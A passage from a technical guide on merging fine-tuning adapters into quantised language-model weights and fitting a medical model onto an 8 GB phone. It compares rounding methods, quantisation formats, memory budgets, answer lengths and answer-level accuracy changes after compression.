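| 0.12 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.143 | 0.14 | 0.143 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 0.31 | 0.286 | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.33 | 0.357 |

Unrounded weights behave differently because some of them lie close to a boundary between two codes. Adding the adapter's 0.02 moves 0.03 and 0.31 across a boundary, so each rounds to a value one step higher than it would otherwise. The weight 0.12 rounds to the same value with or without the adapter.

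Over a large matrix these effects balance out. If the original weights lie evenly between boundaries, 0.02 / 0.0714 = 28% of them cross one, so the average movement is 28% of a step, or 0.02, as intended. The movements have a standard deviation of about 0.032, so for any single weight the noise is larger than the intended change. But each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of weights, so much of the noise cancels.

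Real adapters make smaller changes than this. In 16 matrices of the Llama model, Li and colleagues found a median change of 1.8% of the distance to the nearest boundary. Rounding removes almost all of such a change if the base weights are on the grid, but roughly 1% of the weights cross a boundary if they are not.

### Which weights to merge into

Most unpacked NF4 weights fall between the values the phone's format allows, because the two formats rarely share the same grid. Part of the adapter's change therefore survives on either base, and the developer has to choose between two kinds of error.

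Merging the adapter into the unpacked NF4 weights gives a 16-bit copy of the trained model. It also makes NF4's rounding errors permanent, and quantising for the phone adds a second set of errors. In the example block, NF4 restores 0.03 as 0.040. The grid with a step of 0.0714 then rounds 0.040 up to 0.071, whereas it would have rounded the original 0.03 down to 0. Without any adapter, the total error over the block grows from 0.077 to 0.089.

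In *QA-LoRA*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this whole process on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. On seven tests of common-sense reasoning, the model scored 58.3% before fine-tuning and 62.0% with a QLoRA adapter. When they merged the adapter into the unpacked weights and quantised the result to 4 bits with GPTQ, the score fell to 59.8%. The original model scored 57.0% when quantised in the same way. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score by 3.7 points before GPTQ quantisation and by 2.8 points after it.

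Merging into the original weights avoids the double rounding, but the adapter was trained on the NF4 weights, so any correction it learned for NF4's errors now adds a small error. Even so, de Jesus and Nunes's model did clearly better on Tetun medical questions after a merge into the original 16-bit weights than with its adapter on the NF4 base. A 16-bit merge into the unpacked NF4 weights should give nearly the same answers as the NF4 model with its adapter, so this result favours merging into the original weights, at least before the final quantisation.

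Merging into 16-bit weights also involves rounding, but in much finer steps. In bfloat16, a change must be at least about 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight's size to register. Sandha and colleagues deliberately trained very small adapters for Nemotron-3.5, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model, to improve its work as a coding agent without disturbing its reasoning. Merging into bfloat16 kept about a third of the update, measured by its overall size. Merging into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model kept 7%, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

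After a 16-bit merge, a model with a conventionally trained adapter scored 63.5% on a test of computer terminal tasks, almost the same as the original model's 63.3% in the same set-up. The merged file loaded and ran normally, so only the score showed that there was a problem.

The adapters of Sandha and colleagues changed the weights by only about 0.009% of their overall size. Most adapters make larger changes, and those that Li and colleagues trained changed the weights by roughly 0.8%. An ordinary medical adapter should therefore lose much less in a 16-bit merge. The developer can check the loss by doing the addition in 32-bit arithmetic, saving the file, and dividing the size of the change in the saved weights by the size of D.

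### Losses when the base is already on the grid

The worst case is when a developer merges the adapter into a 4-bit model and saves the result in the same format, which rounds the merged weights back to the grid of values the base model already uses. This is hard to avoid when a model's makers released it only in 4 bits. Li and colleagues at the computing company Crusoe measured the damage in September 2026.

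The study tested models with 8 to 158 billion parameters in NVFP4 and MXFP4, two 4-bit formats that recent graphics cards support directly. Both formats can represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. NVFP4 gives each block of 16 weights an 8-bit floating-point scale, while MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales.

Three of the tasks were classification: sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), news stories into four topics (AGNews) and requests to an assistant into 150 types (CLINC150). The fourth, Spider, was turning questions into database queries. For each model and task, Li and colleagues trained one rank-32 adapter in the usual way. They then unpacked the base, added the adapter and quantised the sum with four different methods:

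- Rounding to nearest works as in the example above.
- Scale search tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest squared error in the weights.
- AWQ first rescales the weights according to the sizes of the inputs they receive when the model reads some sample text.
- GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those still to come, so that the layer's output on sample text stays close to what it was.

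The four columns on the right show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the fine-tuned model with its adapter still separate.

| Model and format | Task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, unmerged | Rounding to nearest | Scale search | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 49.2% | 93.0% | −37.4 | −39.1 | −38.9 | −2.5 |
| | AGNews | 76.3% | 93.7% | −13.3 | −13.3 | −13.3 | −1.5 |
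| | CLINC150 | 60.1% | 97.7% | −29.3 | −30.1 | −30.4 | −0.6 |
| | Spider | 62.4% | 70.4% | −9.7 | −9.4 | −9.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | Banking77 | 69.6% | 92.8% | −23.3 | −23.1 | −22.7 | −0.9 |
| | AGNews | 80.8% | 93.9% | −11.1 | −11.2 | −10.8 | −0.3 |
| | CLINC150 | 81.0% | 97.5% | −14.0 | −13.9 | −13.2 | −0.3 |
| | Spider | 71.3% | 73.9% | −3.3 | −3.3 | −2.3 | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 73.9% | 91.7% | −0.8 | −17.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
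| | AGNews | 74.0% | 92.5% | −2.6 | −16.9 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| | CLINC150 | 67.5% | 96.9% | −2.6 | −27.7 | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| | Spider | 71.3% | 72.4% | −1.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | Banking77 | 60.6% | 96.0% | −2.0 | −38.8 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| | AGNews | 33.6% | 90.4% | −3.6 | −59.8 | −10.8 | −2.0 |
| | CLINC150 | 66.0% | 99.0% | −0.8 | −36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Spider | 40.4% | 71.6% | +0.6 | −33.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |

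On several tasks, the merged model in NVFP4 scored close to its level before fine-tuning. After rounding to nearest, Qwen sorted 69.5% of the bank messages correctly, compared with 69.6% before fine-tuning. Llama scored 60.7% on database queries, below its original 62.4%, and kept 15% of its gain from fine-tuning on the bank messages.

As in the rounding example, Li and colleagues explain that a quantiser looking for the 4-bit weights closest to the merged ones will usually find the original weights, because the original weights are already on the grid and the adapter has moved them only slightly. The original block was the closest possible match for 99.4% of 140,000 blocks from the Llama model. A more thorough search does not help, because it finds the original weights more reliably. With scale search, DeepSeek ended below its starting score on all four tasks.

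Plain rounding did much better on MXFP4, almost by accident. It sets each block's scale to the smallest power of two that fits the block's largest weight. If that weight already has the top code, 6, even a tiny increase doubles the scale, and the program has to round the whole block again. This happened in 30.2% of gpt-oss's blocks. In one test, merging only those blocks gave 89.6% accuracy, about the same as merging all blocks, while merging only the others gave 74.7%, the same as the original model.

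GPTQ kept at least 91% of the gain on every task where the gain was large enough to measure reliably. Because it passes each weight's rounding error on to other weights, small changes can add up until they push a weight across a rounding boundary. Xu and colleagues also used GPTQ, which may partly explain their milder loss.

Li and colleagues argue that the ordinary route of fine-tuning at 16 bits, merging and then quantising must have the same loss, because it also adds and rounds. They did not measure this loss, and their own explanation suggests otherwise, since original 16-bit weights are not on a 4-bit grid. A loss of that size is also hard to reconcile with Vitabile and colleagues' 4-bit medical model, which stayed within a point of its 16-bit version. The table is strong evidence against merging into a 4-bit model and rounding back to the same format, but weak evidence about merging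 into the original weights and making a GGUF file. Most of its rows come from a single training run, and none involves medicine or long written answers.

### Training so that the merge is exact

A merge loses nothing if the adapter can make only changes that the final format can store. Several methods ensure this by restricting the adapter to different parts of the quantised weights.

Li and colleagues' method, Scale-QLoRA, keeps every 4-bit code fixed and trains the block scales. The adapter is still a product of two small matrices, but that product has one entry per block instead of one per weight. In the example block, the codes would stay at 2, −7, 0 and 4. If training raised the step from 0.0714 to 0.075, the restored weights would become 0.15, −0.525, 0 and 0.30. Changing the step multiplies all the weights in a block by the same factor, so weights that are zero don't change.

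The scales also need rounding, because the format stores each in 8 bits. At every training step, the program rounds the corrected scales to allowed values before using them, and computes the gradients as if it had not rounded. The merge writes the same rounded scales into the file, so the merged model is bit-for-bit identical to the trained one. When Li and colleagues rounded the scales only at the merge, Llama's accuracy on the bank messages fell from 93.2% to 65.6%. With rounding during training, accuracy was 93.1% before and after the merge.

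Restricting the adapter to scales caused little loss of accuracy in most tests. On 500 bank messages, Scale-QLoRA scored 91.3% and ordinary 16-bit LoRA 90.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But training can be unstable. Two runs of DeepSeek on Spider with identical settings scored 70.2% and 51.8%.

Scale-QLoRA supports NVFP4 and MXFP4, and its guarantee holds only if the model stays in the format it was trained in. Converting scales trained for NVFP4 to powers of two lowered scores by 13.0 points on Banking77 and 8.2 on AGNews. Running the medical model on a phone that needs a Q4_K_M file would require a similar conversion, so Scale-QLoRA does not yet suit that model.

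QA-LoRA, from Xu and colleagues at Huawei, uses the zero-point, an offset that some integer formats store for each block along with its scale. The restored weight is then

weight = step × code + offset

and adding the same number to every weight in the block means adding it to the offset. If the offset in the example block goes from 0 to 0.02, the restored weights become 0.163, −0.48, 0.02 and 0.306. The change of 0.02 that rounding erased earlier now survives in full, and no code has changed.

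For this to work, the adapter must add the same amount to every weight in a block. QA-LoRA ensures this by summing the inputs that belong to each block before they reach the adapter. With 2,560 inputs and blocks of 32, the adapter receives 80 sums. At rank 16, its first matrix shrinks from 2,560 × 16 to 80 × 16 entries, so the whole adapter has 42,240 weights instead of 81,920.

Xu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning with QLoRA, merging the adapter, and then quantizing the merged model with GPTQ. They used LLaMA models trained on FLAN v2, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The scores are for MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt.

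| Bits per weight | 7B, QLoRA then GPTQ | 7B, QA-LoRA | 13B, QLoRA then GPTQ | 13B, QA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.4% | 47.0% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 44.7% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 33.2% | 38.9% | 44.1% |

Before the merge, the QLoRA models scored 44.3% and 51.9%. Merging and quantising to 4 bits lowered the smaller model's score by 2.9 points and barely changed the larger one's. At 2 bits, the smaller QLoRA model's score fell to about chance level. QA-LoRA's 7B model also beat QLoRA's unmerged 7B model, so the merge explains only part of QA-LoRA's advantage at 4 bits. On the 65B model, QA-LoRA scored slightly lower than QLoRA with GPTQ.

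QA-LoRA requires a format that stores offsets precisely. NF4, NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no offsets. Q4_K_M has them for most of its weights but rounds them to a few bits, so the merge would no longer be exact.

*LoTA-QAF* (2025) changes the codes directly. Its two adapter matrices contain only −1, 0 and 1, so their product contains only whole numbers. Where an entry of the product passes a threshold, the merge moves the matching weight's code up or down by one. This adjustment is coarse, but the result needs no further rounding. In the example, code 2 might become 3, which would raise the restored weight from 0.143 to 0.214.

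*L4Q* (2024) keeps an ordinary adapter but changes how it is trained. At each step, the program adds the adapter to the base weights, rounds the sum and computes the loss on the rounded weights. Changes too small to alter a rounded weight don't affect the loss, so training has to find changes large enough to do so. Li and colleagues tested their own version of this method and found that merging changed its accuracy by at most 0.2 points on any task.

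Rounding every weight at every training step is slow. On the Llama model, a step took 1,401 milliseconds, compared with 357 for Scale-QLoRA and 308 for ordinary training. The export program also has to round exactly as the training program did. Li and colleagues quantised one merged model with several common tools, and no two outputs were identical. One tool's default setting lowered accuracy on the bank messages by about a point.

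Sandha and colleagues used the same principle to preserve their small updates. They rounded the merged weights at every training step, using the scales NVIDIA shipped. Their 16-bit model scored 69.1% on the terminal tasks, 5.6 points above the conventionally trained adapter. Both merges changed the weights by the same amount, so the gain came from training on the rounded weights.

### Quantisation-aware training in phone models

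Companies that make models for phones often use quantisation-aware training, which keeps high-precision weights but rounds them in each forward pass so that the model learns to work with the values it will have on the device. This takes more memory than QLoRA because the high-precision weights have to stay on the graphics card.

Meta combined simulated rounding with adapters to make the compressed 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 that it released in 2024. According to *Lightweight Llama Models*, a personal summary of Meta's announcement, Meta started with a fine-tuned 16-bit model and ran another full round of fine-tuning with simulated rounding. It then froze those weights, trained adapters on every layer, and finally adjusted the weights and adapters together using examples of preferred and rejected answers.

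Distributors label these files "QLoRA", so they are easy to mistake for ordinary QLoRA models. Software Mansion's list of phone models, for example, has an entry called *LLAMA3_2_3B_QLORA*, but its filename ends in "qat_lora". The adapter in such a file was trained alongside a base model already trained to tolerate rounding, unlike the base in ordinary QLoRA. Software Mansion now marks the entry as deprecated and recommends a version made with SpinQuant, which rotates the weight matrices before rounding and needs no full retraining.

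A smaller developer can use a similar recipe from PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. It freezes the base, trains adapters, and simulates rounding on both, because the adapters will later be merged into the quantised weights. The announcement, *Speeding up QAT by 1.89x with LoRA*, reports that the recipe used 36.1% less memory than full quantisation-aware training and recovered 52.7% of the accuracy lost to quantisation. The merge is not exact, because rounding the base and the adapter separately is not the same as rounding their sum. The example command is for an 8-billion-parameter model on four graphics cards.

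*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple trained with quantisation-aware training at 2 bits per weight. The weights take up about 0.75 GB, plus a little more for the token embedding table, which uses 4 bits per weight according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*. Apple used the same kind of training for its third generation of models, developed with Google and released in 2026, and reports substantial compression "while maintaining high accuracy".

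The collapse of the 7B QLoRA model in Xu and colleagues' tests suggests that training with rounding is close to necessary at 2 bits. Ordinary quantisation of a merged model often loses little at 4 bits, so a developer with one graphics card can reasonably try that first.

### Choosing a route

For the medical model, the sensible starting point is to merge the adapter into the original 16-bit weights, save that file as the reference, and quantise from it. If the 16-bit file does worse than the NF4 model with its separate adapter, it is worth trying to merge the adapter into the unpacked NF4 weights instead. A quick way to check whether quantisation has erased the adapter's changes is to quantise the base model with and without the adapter merged in, using the same settings, and count the codes and scales that differ. If almost none do, the phone will effectively be running the original model.

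| Route | When to use it | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the adapter separate | The phone's software supports adapters, and several tasks share one base or the adapter will need frequent updates | Slower answers, or answers that resemble the original model's because the software skips or weakens the adapter |
| Merge into the original 16-bit weights, then quantise | The default for GGUF and most other phone formats | The merged 16-bit model scores lower than the NF4 model with its adapter |
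| Merge into the unpacked NF4 weights, then quantise to another format | The merge into the original weights has failed that test | The 16-bit file matches the trained model, but the phone file scores clearly lower |
| Merge into a 4-bit model and return to the same format | Only when no 16-bit weights exist, and then with GPTQ | Accuracy falls back to about its level before fine-tuning, with no error message |
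| QA-LoRA | The phone's format stores a precise offset for each block | Scores drop at export because the format rounds the offsets or lacks them |
| Scale-QLoRA | The device runs NVFP4 or MXFP4 directly | Scores vary widely between training runs, or drop after conversion to another format |
| Quantisation-aware training with adapters | Ordinary quantisation loses too much, especially at 2 or 3 bits, and more computing power is available | The model does well with simulated rounding but worse as a phone file, because the export program rounds differently |

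## Choosing a model size and bit width for the device

The merged medical model is a 16-bit file of about 8 GB, so it won't fit in the memory of an 8 GB phone alongside the operating system. The developer can store each weight in fewer bits, start again from a model with fewer parameters, or do both. The choice depends on how much accuracy the model loses in each format and how much memory the phone has available.

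### How llama.cpp formats round

A GGUF file holds the model's weights, vocabulary and chat template, along with the settings that llama.cpp needs. The name of a quantization format gives its approximate number of bits per weight, its rounding method and sometimes a letter for its size. For instance, Q4_K_M is the medium version of the 4-bit K format.

At 4 bits, the K format stores an offset for each block as well as a scale. In the earlier example block (0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31), plain rounding used codes from −7 to 7 and a step of 0.0714. Codes 5 to 7 went unused because no positive weight was large enough. With an offset, the 16 codes can span the range from the smallest weight to the largest, so the step shrinks to (0.31 + 0.50) / 15 = 0.054. The restored weights are 0.094, −0.50, 0.04 and 0.31, and the total error falls from 0.077 to 0.036.

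To limit the cost of all these scales and offsets, the format compresses them too, much as double quantisation does in QLoRA. It groups eight blocks of 32 weights, stores each block's scale and offset in 6 bits apiece, and adds two 16-bit numbers for the whole group. Each weight therefore takes

4 + (8 × 12 + 2 × 16) / 256 = 4.5 bits.

Q4_K_M also mixes precisions. It stores the token table in a nominally 6-bit format that takes 6.56 bits per weight. In about half the layers, it uses the same format for the value matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, which are both sensitive to rounding. In a Qwen3 model with 4.02 billion parameters, this format covers about 884 million weights. The whole model averages 4.95 bits per weight, and the file is about 2.5 GB.

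The I formats use less regular lists of values. IQ4_NL has 16 unevenly spaced values, like NF4. IQ3_XXS encodes weights in groups of four. An 8-bit number selects each group's magnitudes from 256 stored patterns, and the format stores the signs separately. Including scales, this takes 3.06 bits per weight. Looking up patterns takes extra computation, so a smaller I file does not always run faster.

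Both families can use importance weighting. Before quantising, llama.cpp runs sample text through the model and records how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. It then chooses each block's scale to minimise the squared rounding errors, counting errors more heavily where large inputs would magnify them.

In the example block, a step of 0.054 gives a squared error of 0.00078. A step of 0.0517 restores 0.12 exactly but restores 0.03 and 0.31 less accurately, for a squared error of 0.0014. Without importance weighting, the program would choose 0.054. If the inputs to the weight 0.12 are twice as large as the others, that weight's squared error counts four times. The error for 0.054 then rises to 0.0028 while the error for 0.0517 stays at 0.0014, so the program would choose 0.0517.

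### GPTQ and AWQ

GPTQ and AWQ also use sample text, but developers apply them mostly to models that run on graphics cards.

GPTQ passes each weight's rounding error on to the weights it has not yet rounded. Take two weights, 0.12 and 0.33, whose inputs are always equal, so that only their sum, 0.45, matters. With a step of 0.0714, plain rounding gives 0.143 and 0.357, which add up to 0.50. GPTQ rounds 0.12 up to 0.143, subtracts the excess of 0.023 from the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.307 to 0.286. The sum is now 0.429, and the error has fallen from 0.05 to 0.021.

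Real inputs are only partly related, so GPTQ measures how they vary together. If X contains the layer's inputs on the sample text, it computes H = XᵀX. After rounding weight w_q to ŵ_q, it changes each remaining weight w_j by

−(w_q − ŵ_q) × [H⁻¹]_jq / [H⁻¹]_qq

If the inputs were unrelated, all these corrections would be zero and GPTQ would give the same result as plain rounding. GPTQ fits the corrections to the sample text, so they can be less useful if that text is very unlike the text the model handles in use.

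AWQ protects the channels (the separate inputs to a layer) that carry the largest numbers. It multiplies the weights on each of these channels by a factor and divides the input by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged before rounding. For example, doubling a weight of 0.12 gives 0.24, which rounds to 0.214. Halving the input then makes the weight act like 0.107, so its error is 0.013 instead of 0.023 without the scaling.

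The largest weight in the block is still 0.50, so the step stays the same for the other weights. A factor of 5 would raise 0.12 to 0.60 and widen the step for the whole block. AWQ therefore tries a range of factors and keeps the ones that change the layer's output least on the sample text.

Files made with either method also use more than four bits per weight. A common setting stores a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset for every 128 weights, for a total of 4.16 bits per weight. Many exports also leave the token embedding table at 16 bits. With both choices, a file for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would be about 2.7 GB, or 5.3 bits per weight, slightly larger than the Q4_K_M file.

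### What compression cost MedPsy

The best evidence on size and bit width for a medical model that runs on a phone comes from MedPsy. Vitabile and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 10 million questions answered by a 235-billion-parameter medical model, then used reinforcement learning on exam questions. At 16 bits, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 70.5% on seven medical tests with fixed answers, about the same as Google's 27-billion-parameter MedGemma.

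They then converted both models to six GGUF formats, using importance weighting for every format below 8 bits. Besides the seven tests, they used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. A language model marks the responses using criteria written by 262 physicians. The combined score is the mean of the HealthBench score and the average on the seven tests. The bits per weight in the table are calculated from the paper's rounded file sizes, so they could be off by about 0.1.

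| Format | Bits per weight, 4B | Size, 4B | Seven tests, 4B | HealthBench, 4B | Change in combined score, 4B | Size, 1.7B | Change in combined score, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 8.3 GB | 70.54 | 74 | | 3.8 GB | |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 4.4 GB | 70.25 | 74 | −0.15 | 2.1 GB | 0.00 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | 2.6 GB | 69.92 | 73 | −0.81 | 1.2 GB | −0.73 |
| IQ4_NL | 4.8 | 2.5 GB | 69.50 | 73 | −1.02 | 1.2 GB | −1.70 |
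| IQ4_XS | 4.6 | 2.4 GB | 69.39 | 73 | −1.08 | 1.1 GB | −1.79 |
| IQ3_M | 3.9 | 2.0 GB | 68.55 | 73 | −1.50 | 0.98 GB | −3.58 |
| IQ3_XXS | 3.5 | 1.8 GB | 64.42 | 69 | −5.56 | 0.85 GB | −12.46 |

Q4_K_M cuts the size of both models by more than two thirds and lowers each model's score by less than a point. The second decimal of that change means little, because the HealthBench scores are whole numbers and rounding alone could move the change by half a point either way.

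Below 4 bits, the smaller model deteriorates about twice as fast as the larger one. Vitabile and colleagues suggest that it has less redundancy, so each rounding error does more damage. They advise against using it below 4 bits for medical purposes.

At about 2 GB, the developer can choose the larger model in IQ3_M or the smaller one in Q8_0. The larger model scores higher, with 68.6 against 62.6 on the seven tests and 73 against 70 on HealthBench. In IQ3_XXS, the smallest format, it loses nearly all of this advantage. Its combined score is 66.7 at 1.8 GB, while the smaller model in Q4_K_M reaches 65.6 at 1.2 GB.

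Importance weighting helped the smaller model more. In Q4_K_M, it raised the average on the seven tests from 60.6 to 62.2 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 69.6 to 69.9 for the larger one. On MedQA, a set of US licensing exam questions, weighting added 3.64 points. The paper reports gains of up to 4.69 points on single tests, but that figure is the MedQA gap between the unweighted file and the 16-bit model. At 8 bits there was little rounding error left to reduce, and weighting made no clear difference.

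The averages also hide differences between tests. In Q4_K_M, the larger model lost 1.7 points on MedXpertQA, the hardest of the seven tests, and 1.3 on MedQA, but gained 1.1 on PubMedQA. PubMedQA has only 500 questions, so that gain could easily be chance. None of these scores shows how many individual answers changed.

Vitabile and colleagues are contractors for Tether AI Research, which developed the models and paid for the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Losses at 4 bits can also be larger, as they were for the untrained Gemma 4 12B in de Jesus and Nunes's Tetun test.

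The paper also mentions no adapters, which matters to a developer using QLoRA. Its training appendix describes runs on 32 data-centre graphics cards with a learning rate of 0.00002, close to the best rate for full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' tests. Vitabile and colleagues therefore probably trained all the weights. Their results show how rounding affects a medical model of this size, but not whether the smaller changes from a merged adapter would survive rounding equally well.

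### Memory on an 8 GB phone

The model file is only part of what the phone has to hold. As the model reads and writes, every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it does not have to compute them again for the next token. This attention cache grows with the conversation:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

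The larger MedPsy model has 36 layers. Its attention runs in 32 parallel units, or heads, but each group of four shares one set of keys and values, which leaves eight key-value heads. Each has a size of 128. With 8,192 tokens and two bytes per number, the cache takes

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 8,192 × 2 = 1.21 billion bytes, or 1.21 GB.

Without sharing between heads it would take 4.8 GB, more than the weights themselves.

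The software also needs working memory for intermediate results. On an Apple laptop with an input of about 8,000 tokens, Vitabile and colleagues measured peak memory use of 4.83 GB for the Q4_K_M file. Subtracting 2.6 GB for the weights and 1.21 GB for the cache leaves 1.0 GB. The same subtraction gives 1.1 GB for the IQ3_M file and 1.0 GB for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so 1 GB is a reasonable allowance for working memory.

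The phone's free memory depends on its maker, its system version and what other apps are open. If the operating system and background apps use 3.5 GB of its 8 GB, 4.5 GB is left.

| Item | Q4_K_M, 8,192 tokens | Q4_K_M, 4,096 tokens | IQ3_M, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.6 GB | 2.6 GB | 2.0 GB |
| Attention cache | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 1.2 GB |
| Working memory | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB |
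| Total | 4.8 GB | 4.2 GB | 4.2 GB |
| Left over from 4.5 GB | −0.3 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |

On this assumption, Q4_K_M with 8,192 tokens does not fit. Halving the conversation limit saves as much memory as dropping to IQ3_M and does not reduce accuracy on short questions. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would save nearly as much, about 0.57 GB, but MedPsy's tests do not cover its effect on medical answers.

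The cache limit cannot shrink much further for a model that reasons before it answers. Hugging Face's *MedGemma 1.5 4B IT* describes a phone conversion of an earlier Google medical model that caps the cache at 2,048 tokens to save memory. MedPsy-4B averages 1,405 tokens per HealthBench answer, so one long question and its answer could fill a cache of that size.

Long inputs are slow on a phone. The 1.7-billion-parameter MedPsy model, running on a OnePlus 13's processor, took 94 seconds to read 4,134 tokens before it produced its first word.

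If the sum is slightly too high, the app may still start because llama.cpp can map the file into memory. The system can then drop parts of the weights and read them back from storage. But generating each token requires all the weights, so answers become very slow. If memory runs out altogether, the system closes the app.

Vitabile and colleagues' phone test peaked at 3.98 GB of memory on a OnePlus 13, which comes with at least 12 GB, so it doesn't show whether an 8 GB phone could supply that much. Q4_K_M with a limit of 4,096 tokens is still the sensible first choice for the medical model, and IQ3_M is the fallback if the phone has less free memory than assumed in the calculation.

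### Why answer length matters as much as bit width

To produce one token, the phone has to read all the weights from memory, so a model with a smaller file usually runs faster. The total wait also depends on how many tokens the model writes. Vitabile and colleagues measured both on an Apple M5 Pro laptop with 30 exam questions.

| Model and format | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
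|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-1.7B, Q4_K_M | 171.0 | 994 | 5.9 s | 156 J |
| MedPsy-4B, IQ3_M | 95.0 | 768 | 8.3 s | 220 J |
| MedPsy-4B, Q4_K_M | 83.9 | 738 | 8.75 s | 232 J |
| Qwen3-4B before medical training, Q4_K_M | 82.2 | 2,727 | 34.6 s | 917 J |

Going from Q4_K_M to IQ3_M made the 4-billion-parameter model 13% faster per token but only 5% faster per answer, because its answers were slightly longer. Medical training left the speed per token almost unchanged but cut the time per answer by 75%, because the answers were much shorter. The smaller model produces tokens twice as fast as the larger one but writes about a third more of them, so its speed advantage is smaller per answer. The energy figures are the time per answer multiplied by a constant 26.5 watts.

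On a phone, the difference affects whether anyone would wait for an answer. MedPsy-4B generated 6.63 tokens per second on the OnePlus 13, so 738 tokens would take just under two minutes and 2,727 would take nearly seven. In the phone test, the larger model took 105 seconds and used 508 joules per answer, while the smaller model took 56 seconds and used 420 joules. Each figure is based on three questions, so it is only a rough guide.

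The shorter answers came mainly from reinforcement learning. Vitabile and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers and subtracted a penalty that rose steadily from zero at 2,048 tokens to one point at 4,096. An answer of 3,072 tokens therefore lost half a point, as much as the model earned for a correct answer without reasoning. In a separate comparison on three of the tests, adding this penalty to the first stage of reinforcement learning lowered the larger model's average score by one point.

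A developer without the resources for reinforcement learning can limit the model's reasoning when it runs. Capping reasoning at 600 tokens lowered MedPsy-4B's score on the seven tests from 70.5 to 69.5, a loss close to that from Q4_K_M. A 300-token cap lowered it to 68.1. The 300-token cap lowered the original Qwen3 model's score by 3.7 points, and its final answers became longer, perhaps because it moved some of its reasoning there. Short, complete reference answers in the training file are therefore worth the effort for the medical model.

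### MedGemma 2 E4B

Developers can also start from MedGemma 2, a newer medical model that Google announced on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes it as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. The small version, E4B, is for phones and laptops. It scores 82.3% on MedQA, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026).

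MedPsy-4B scored 84.4% on the same exam, but a two-point lead is too small to show that it is the better model. Vitabile and colleagues measured only 64.4% for MedGemma 1.5 4B, so differences in test set-up can change scores by more than two points.

The "4B" in E4B understates the model's size. It has about 8 billion parameters, 4.5 billion of which count as "effective", according to Toolome's *MedGemma 2*, an entry in a directory of biology tools. Most of the others are in per-layer embeddings, tables from which each layer looks up a few numbers for the current token. The phone needs only a small part of these tables at a time and can leave the rest in storage.

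Google's phone software, LiteRT-LM, keeps the per-layer embeddings out of memory and loads the image and audio parts only when a task requires them, according to Google's *blazing fast on device genai with litert lm*. Google lists the phone file of Gemma 4 E4B, the general model on which MedGemma 2 E4B builds, at 3.65 GB. Of this, 2.24 GB are main weights that stay in memory and 0.67 GB are embeddings that the software maps from storage, according to *gemma 4 E4B it litert lm*. For text-only questions, models like this therefore need less memory than their file size suggests.

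Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that the compressed LiteRT-LM build of the medical version needs about 4 to 5 GB. At the upper end of that range, it would not fit in the 4.5 GB assumed above. It generates 17.2 tokens per second on the Galaxy S26 Ultra and 21.7 on the iPhone 17 Pro, the slowest and fastest of the three phones for which Google lists speeds.

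According to Faisal, Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed build, so the accuracy lost to compression is unknown. The 82.3% on MedQA is not a substitute for testing that build, and a developer who wants to ship it on phones has to compare it with the full-size model first.

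## Comparing the compressed model with the original, answer by answer

The medical model now exists as a 16-bit file and a Q4_K_M file. The developer has to compare the two files' answers one question at a time, because answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the overall score.

### How similar scores hide changed answers

Suppose both files answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

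| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model right | 640 | 60 |
| 16-bit model wrong | 55 | 245 |

Of 1,000 questions, the 16-bit model gets 700 right and the compressed model gets 695 right. The scores differ by only half a percentage point, but 115 answers (11.5%) changed, with 60 going from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right.

You can tell very little about the number of flips from scores alone. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models each score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 20% to 60%, so the share of flips can be anything from 80% down to zero. The paper's headline flip rate of 31.8% is a mistake because it includes questions that both models got wrong. The accuracies in the paper imply a rate of 15.4%.

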